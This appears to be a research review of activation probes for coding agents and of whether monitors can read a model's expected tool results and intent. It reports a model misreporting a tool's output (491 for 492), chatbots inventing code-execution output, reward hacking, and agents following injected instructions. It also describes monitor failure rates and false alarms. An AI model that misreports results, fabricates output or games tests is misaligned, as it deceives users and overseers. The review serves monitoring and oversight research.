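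There is some evidence that changing a coding agent's activations can improve its work. *TACT*, a method that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2026, checks the residual stream for signs that the agent is reasoning repeatedly about information it already has or issuing commands without taking in the latest results. It then adjusts the activations to counteract these habits. In a separate test, *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) found that TACT improved results on coding tasks by 2% to 7%.

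These gains came from changing how the agent worked, so they don't show that it had been using a forecast of its test results. Adjusting a signal also may not help, even when the signal can be read. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that 29 ways of steering a model away from a kind of reasoning error that probes could detect in medical questions produced essentially no improvement.

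## Do activations hold the result a model expects from a tool call?

Researchers have used activations to predict whether a model needs a tool, whether it will call one, and how its calls depend on each other. These studies did not try to recover the result the model expects from the tool. The most direct evidence about expected results is a single example from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 computed an answer before calling a tool and then reported that answer as the tool's output.

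### Whether the model needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tasks that the models could try to answer directly or with a tool. Some tasks required arithmetic, some required factual knowledge, and others required following a procedure, such as predicting what code prints. The code ranged from `print(2+3)` to an algorithm with 20 iterations.

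Sun and colleagues made each model answer the tasks without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool for that model if it failed. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. Within a single difficulty level it was still at least 0.83, so the probe wasn't only separating easy tasks from hard ones. But it may have been using the topic, since the hard factual questions, for example, were about invented people and events.

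The label records only whether a model can get the answer, not the answer itself. The probe therefore predicts whether the model's own attempt will succeed, much like the probes that predict whether code will pass its tests.

### Whether the model will call one

Models often call tools they don't need and fail to call tools they do need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models attempt each problem ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether they used it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, the results were:

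| Model | Called the calculator unnecessarily | Needed it but didn't call | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% |

On 817 factual questions, the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict need and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. Both often worked. To compare the directions that the two probes read, they used cosine similarity:

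`cos(w_need, w_call) = (w_need · w_call) / (‖w_need‖ ‖w_call‖)`

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was close to 0 in the late layers at the last token, where the model chooses its next word. That is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. But in most of the mismatches that Cheng and colleagues traced, the probe had identified the need correctly and the model had acted against it. Making Qwen3-8B follow the need probe reduced its arithmetic mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% on problems not used to train the probe.

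Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but the probe may account for some of the apparent knowledge. As the paper points out, long sums with large numbers look hard, so a probe could learn to recognise them even if the model had not estimated its own ability.

The table also shows which problems to examine for expected results. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems that it had solved in all ten attempts without one. It could have predicted the calculator's output on these problems, although it may have needed to write out its working.

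Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed the decision directly. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, Qwen3-8B called a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model replied in text. Gong and colleagues took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt after layer 24 and averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

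`μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)`

Adding this vector made the model start a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" prompt. The same vector, with its length adjusted, worked every time for web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer-service conversations, adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, while subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

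The vector can't contain the expected result of any particular call. Averaging over 300 tasks removes nearly everything specific to any one task, and the same vector triggers calls with unrelated results.

Hidden states also contain some information about which tool a model will choose. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) deleted the requested tool from the list in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B then named a different listed tool for 13 of 15 requests. A late hidden state at the last prompt token predicted 9 of those 13 choices, whereas guessing would be right about once in 14 tries. *Structured but Silent* (2026) looks for the kinds of capability a request demands, which is also information about the call rather than its result.

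### Which calls depend on which

If an agent looks up a customer, gets the ID 48213, and uses that ID to look up an order, the second call depends on the first. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, recorded 105 runs of Qwen3-32B on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. They counted a call as dependent if its arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters from an earlier call's output. By this definition, 286 of the 1,129 pairs of calls were dependent.

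A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of both calls identified the dependent pairs with an AUC of 0.869. The AUC was 0.792 using only the calls' positions, 0.823 using positions and tool names, and 0.830 using a set of features that included overlapping text. The hidden states therefore added a little information beyond these features. The second call's arguments are already in the text by the end of that call, so the probe detected an existing dependency rather than predicting one.

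Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the probe depends on the structure of the calls or on the values that pass between them. They replaced an ID in one tool's response with another valid ID and reran the agent from there. In a separate test, they replaced a whole response with an empty one. They report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.06 for the changed ID and 0.87 for the empty response, and conclude that the probe depends on structure.

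Those two figures appear to measure different things. The 0.06 is the change in how far the probe's reconstructed dependency graph was from the correct graph. The 0.87 is how far the reconstructed graph moved from the one for the original run. On the first measure, the empty response had no effect either (0.00). Only 32 of the 120 changed IDs were ones that a later call should have used.

In a more convincing test on a second benchmark, Sun and Kazakov replayed 185 fixed runs, so the agent could not respond to the change by making different calls. The effect on the reconstructed graph was 0.02 for a changed value and 0.70 for an empty response.

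A model could thus represent that a lookup will supply an ID for the next call without representing which ID. But the experiment doesn't show that the activations lack the values, because Sun and Kazakov trained the probe only to detect dependencies.

### A model that expected 491 when the tool returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model does seem to have held a specific expected value. In automated tests, the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising, typically claiming that the tool had returned the more expected result. In one test, the prompt described a program whose correct answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

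Anthropic investigated with an attribution graph, which estimates how features in a model's activations influence each other and the next token. The graph showed two competing influences on the answer: attention to the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active, and attention to the user's message, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this computation had the stronger influence.

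This is evidence of value prediction in a frontier model on a tool-use task. It also suggests that the prediction affected what the model wrote after the result arrived, which few of the probing studies can show. But it is only one example, and Anthropic chose it because the model had misreported the result, so it can't show how often models hold such predictions. Anthropic doesn't describe removing the "91" feature to confirm its effect, and the first digit, 4, could have come from the tool. The graph locates the prediction in the user's message, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states in the tool call contained it too.

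After the model wrote "491", features related to deception and mistakes became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to put activations into words, which described the assistant as giving "a subtly wrong answer". Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy after misreporting the number. These signals followed the model's false statement, so they don't measure its surprise when 492 first appeared.

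### How agents react to false results

An agent that expects a particular result should be more likely to object when a tool returns something else. *Tools Fail* (2024) tested this with a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. A model needs only a rough expectation to reject −25, but a more exact one to reject 21. According to Kraishan's summary in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models often accepted the false outputs, though a short warning helped.

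Kraishan ran a similar test on longer tasks, including file management, travel booking and trading. Six models completed 1,920 runs, most of which included one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error message. Others silently changed the result, for instance by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem:

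| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

Agents objected to wrong values 32 percentage points more often than to normal results. Reasoning models objected to faults 9.3 points less often than matching models without reasoning. An instruction to check every result made no difference.

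These rates are a poor measure of how often the agents had predicted a value. An agent can't work out a share price in advance, so accepting a false one doesn't show that it fails to predict results it could work out. An agent can also object to a wrong value it hadn't predicted, because the value contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

### Invented results

Chat models without an interpreter have sometimes made up the output of code and presented it as real. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and had no tools. In 84 of them, a user asked it to run code or give the output of a run. The chatbot explicitly said that it lacked some ability in only 35.7% of these. In one conversation, it wrote "Here's the result of running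 the above code", followed by plausible output.

In another conversation, a user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program to search for combinations, then gave an "output" with two:

```
30 + 105 + 248 + 6  = 389
248 + 101 + 26 + 14 = 389
```

Both sums are right, but neither 6 nor 14 was in the user's list, so the program could not have returned them. The invented output matched the user's goal more closely than it matched the code.

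Such cases show that a model can produce a plausible result when the conversation calls for one, but they don't show that its activations held that result while it was writing the code.

### What models know about their tools' responses

Tool documentation often explains how to call a tool without showing what it returns. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let a model try its tools in an isolated environment before starting any tasks. At each step of a later task, they showed the model up to three relevant excerpts from the tools' recorded responses. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75% on 800 tasks from a standard benchmark of tool use, and by about 6 points on 400 new tasks.

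The gain suggests that the model's expectations had often been poor. In the paper's example, an agent passes a file name to a tool called `read`, which needs an identifier returned by another tool, `open`. An agent that makes this mistake evidently doesn't expect the right kind of result from `open`, let alone the right value. However, part of the gain may have come from learning what arguments the tools accept. Models also probably know much more about the output of common Python functions than about a benchmark's own tools.

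Outputs can be easy to predict when they are familiar or repeat earlier text. In *ObsSpec*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a separate small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict what a computer terminal would return to an agent. They wanted to speed up training by letting the agent start its next step before the real output arrived. The model used the text of the run but not the agent's activations, and it predicted the exact output in 66.4% of 47,762 attempts.

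It was right 80.0% of the time for `cat`, which prints a file, because the agent had often written or read the same file earlier. It was right 48.5% of the time for Python commands and almost never for `date`. A probe on the agent's activations could therefore predict many results correctly without revealing anything about what the agent expected.

### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test would use short programs that a model writes and sends to an interpreter, with outputs that don't already appear in the conversation. It could have six steps:

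1. Collect the calls, and discard any in which the model has already written the expected output in its reasoning or a comment.
2. Save the hidden states up to the last token of the call, before the interpreter returns anything.
3. In a separate copy of each conversation, withhold the result and ask the model what it expects.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the output from the hidden states, using only calls where the model's expectation was correct.
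5. Train another predictor on the same calls, but give it only the text of the call.
6. Test both on calls where the model's expectation differs from the true result.

The second step can use the method from *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool calls. The study generates the calls with fast software, then runs the finished text through a version of the model that exposes its hidden states. It saves the final token's hidden state from every fifth layer.

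The last token of the call is the natural place to start probing because the program is complete and the result has not arrived. The experiment should also probe earlier tokens, since the prediction could be stored there instead. Claude Opus 4.6 computed 491 in the user's message, and the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on chains of assignments seemed to keep values at the lines that set them.

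The third step needs a separate copy so that the probe can't read back a stated prediction. The agent in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) writes down the result it expects from each action, and another model compares this with what happens. Written predictions are useful for checking an agent's understanding, but they would make these runs unsuitable for the probe.

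The test cases for the last step could include:

| Situation | Likely expectation | True result |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the sum of squares from 1 to 10, but the code uses `range(1, 10)`, which stops at 9 | 385 | 285 |
| The user says a table has 4 rows and 3 columns, but the file the code counts has 5 rows | 12 cells | 15 cells |
| The code calls `round(2.5)`, and Python rounds halves to the nearest even number | 3 | 2 |

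In the first case, a probe that returns 285 would suggest the activations reflect what the code does, and 385 would suggest they reflect what the user wants. In the second case, nothing in the conversation reveals that the true result is 15, so a probe that reliably returned it would indicate a leak in the experiment.

The predictor that sees only the call shows how much of the result one can guess from the code. A second predictor should see the whole conversation, because the request for the sum of the squares from 1 to 10 already implies 385. These text-only predictors also need to be strong. Montgomery and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter predictor was right in about 75% of the predictions it finished before the tool did, compared with 69% for their small one.

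Even a strong baseline is not conclusive, because the model computes its hidden states from the text, and a sufficiently powerful text-only predictor could in principle match any probe. Comparing two models would help. Suppose that, when asked about the same call to `round(2.5)`, one model expects 2 and the other expects 3. A text-only predictor must give the same answer for both. If probes trained on the same calls recover 2 from one model and 3 from the other, and this holds across many such disagreements, they are probably detecting each model's own expectation.

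Researchers could then test whether the expectation affects behaviour. In the example with the wrong range, they could replace the part of the hidden state that encodes 385 with the corresponding part from a run where the model expects 285. If the model uses its expectation, it should check its code less often after the replacement.

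## Could a monitor read a model's intent from the result it expects?

Developers often want to know what a model is trying to do before its code runs. One hopeful argument is that its activations could tell them:

1. A model that runs code for a purpose must represent what the code will achieve.
2. That representation lies in its activations.
3. A monitor can therefore read it, even though the code runs outside the model.

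The claim about where the representation lies is fairly safe, because anything the model infers about its code has to be in its activations unless the model has written it down.

Models often call a tool without knowing what it will return, which weakens the claim that a model must represent what its code will achieve. For example, a model can't represent the hash of a file it hasn't seen, but it may still represent why it wants the hash, such as to check that a download is intact. A monitor might therefore be able to read the model's purpose even when the model has no expected value.

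It is also unclear whether a monitor could read the representation. Studies of tool calls have not yet tested whether expected results can be recovered, and training a probe to recognise intent requires examples where the intent is known.

### Intended, expected and actual results

The argument conflates three things that can differ. The intended effect is what the model is trying to achieve by running the code. The expected result is what the model internally predicts the code will do or return. The actual result is what happens when the code runs.

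An expected result doesn't always reveal the intended effect. Suppose a model deletes a large log file to free up disk space, and expects that this will also destroy the only record of who logged in. A monitor that read this expectation could tell that the model foresaw losing the record, but not whether it deleted the file to destroy the record.

The intended effect may also become clear only over several calls. In July 2026, after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new long-running model, OpenAI wrote that safety checks should also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

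### Three cases

These lines of Python show how the three can come apart:

```python
shutil.rmtree("/srv/backups")                     # deletes a folder
[m for m in inbox if "invoice" in m.subject]      # searches unseen email
[f.delete() for f in files if f.age_days < 30]    # has a bug
```

In the third case, the user asked the model to delete files more than 30 days old, but the code deletes the newer ones. Developers could look for problems in the code's text, in the model's activations, or in a test run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do no lasting harm.

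| Case | Code's text | Sandboxed run | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A folder called "backups" will disappear | Which files it contains, if the sandbox has a copy | Perhaps whether the model represents them as obsolete or as the only copies |
| Search | What the model is looking for | Which emails match, if the sandbox has the real inbox | Perhaps what the model wants them for, but not which ones match |
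| Bug | The wrong comparison, if the reader knows the request | New files disappear and old ones remain | Probably an expectation that the old files will disappear |

A probe may detect a danger that another monitor misses, even though a monitor hardly needs activations to tell what the deletion does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect when Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, was helping with a cyberattack. In one simulated conversation, a user asked for a billing database to be destroyed and described this as routine offboarding. The probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and its command, while a text monitor, the language model Kimi K3, flagged none of them. But the text already contained the information the monitor needed, because the user had asked for the data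 to become unrecoverable.

In the search case, the same line could begin ordinary bookkeeping or fraud, depending on what the model does next with the emails. It may not have decided that yet. Even if it has, probes of coding agents lose most of their accuracy when they predict many steps ahead.

In the case of the bug, reading the model's expectation could mislead a monitor. The model has no harmful intent and predicts that the code will delete the right files, so a monitor that looked only for harmful intent would miss the bug. Running the code in a sandbox would expose it immediately. A probe for correctness might also help, though such probes do worse on unfamiliar kinds of code.

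### When would activations add anything?

An ideal reader of the text could match any probe, but real text monitors fall short of that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of four settings.

Activations seem most likely to help a monitor when the same text fits two states of the model. Suppose a model reports that it has repaired a program, but a sandboxed run shows that it still fails. The model may have made an honest mistake, or it may have expected the failure and not said so. The code, the report and the run could be identical in both cases, but the activations might differ.

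Reading intent this way would require only outcome prediction, which probes have detected more often than value prediction. But much of what existing probes detect seems to be the difficulty of the problem. Such a probe would indicate an expected failure whenever a model worked on a hard problem, which would make honest mistakes look like concealment. A useful probe would have to distinguish attempts where the model expected to fail from attempts at the same problem where it did not.

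Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) gives the optimistic case. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals, compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. One of the internet texts that activated it most was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests. That text has little to do with the details of any one program, so the direction probably represents something general about gaming a measure. Goodfire's probes also caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed.

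These results suggest that a monitor can learn something about what a model is doing without recovering any result the model expects. They give less support to the claim that models "know" they are cheating. The direction responds to text about other people's cheating, so it may partly indicate that cheating is a topic in the conversation.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested a more precise question about why a model acted. They gave models the same question with and without an added influence. In one task, an agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and the influence was an instruction to accept it, hidden in the tool's response. When the model gave the answer that the influence encouraged, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the influence.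 The researchers could check this by running the model both ways, so nobody had to judge its intent.

Their monitors were small sets of extra weights that turned on after the model had answered and could use all its earlier activations. Some monitors used activations from the original run. Others used activations from the same model reading an altered transcript: a paraphrase, the same words packed into one message, or the original conversation with a note saying it was a replay.

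Across four models, monitors using the original activations had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. They outperformed the best alternative in every case, but by at most 0.014. A much simpler measure, the model's relative preference between its two possible answers, scored 0.92 to 0.96. Most of the useful information was therefore still available when the same model reread the conversation.

The original activations helped more on examples where paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. In those cases, the decision may depend on wording that an altered transcript doesn't preserve. The models had to answer in a single token without reasoning first, so it is unclear how far the results apply to an agent that reasons at length and writes code.

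### Probes for tool errors under attack

A monitor trained on ordinary use may fail when someone tries to manipulate the agent. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary tool use by three models. They then tested whether the probes could predict incorrect tool calls in ordinary use and under three kinds of attack. A call counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's reference solution.

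They compared the probes with three simple measures of uncertainty. One was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table gives the AUC for the probe, followed by the AUC for entropy:

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 9B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
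| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher than the probe in all twelve comparisons, but most of the differences could be due to chance. In their main test, Bhandari and Lingthep found significant differences only for the larger Qwen model under system override, where all three uncertainty measures beat the probe. The probe's AUC was 0.431, which means it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than incorrect ones.

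The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the probes. They used a single last-layer hidden state from before the model wrote the call, whereas entropy came from the tokens of the call. The probes also had only 1,027 training records across the three models. Other layers, later tokens or more data might give better results.

Neither method measures intent. An agent may show little uncertainty while carrying out an attacker's instruction, and a well-intentioned agent may make an incorrect call.

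### Probes that laboratories use

Some AI companies already use activation probes as monitors, mainly because probes reuse activations the monitored model computes anyway and so add little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

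Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages. These tests covered only what users sent to the model, so they don't show whether a probe could detect a purpose that arises while the model writes code.

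According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring of its agents. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

The Beam probe has the most detailed results for agents that use tools. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At a stricter setting, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

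The labels came from a language model that read the conversations and answered a series of questions about each chunk. The probe learned to reproduce those judgements quickly and with little compute, which is valuable in practice. But the labelling model could already make them from the text, so the result doesn't show that the activations held intentions missing from the text.

### False alarms when harm is rare

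Even a fairly accurate monitor can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |

Of the 1,007 alarms, 8 are correct, or about one in 126. For half of the alarms to be correct, a monitor that still caught 8 harmful calls could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 harmless calls, or 0.08%.

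False alarms also build up over a long run. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls is:

`1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401`

AUC doesn't reveal these problems because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce far too many alarms. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. By the study's own standard, 38 cases were slightly too few for a firm conclusion.

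Some probes have much lower false-alarm rates than the monitor in the table. The Beam probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and at the same setting it flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations in a separate test set. If both rates held for 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, the probe would raise about 9 true alarms and 56 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven would be correct. The text monitors flagged at most 0.09% of the harmless sessions, but they judged each session as a whole instead of checking every token.

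A probe can select calls for a slower, more accurate reviewer to judge. In the example with 1,007 alarms, the reviewer would examine about a tenth of the calls instead of all of them. Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement in which a language model judged only the 8% of prompts that the probe was unsure about. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The two harmful calls that the probe missed in the example would not reach the reviewer.

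The same monitor would be much more useful where bad behaviour is common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks. If half of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, a monitor that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other runs would raise 4,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones.
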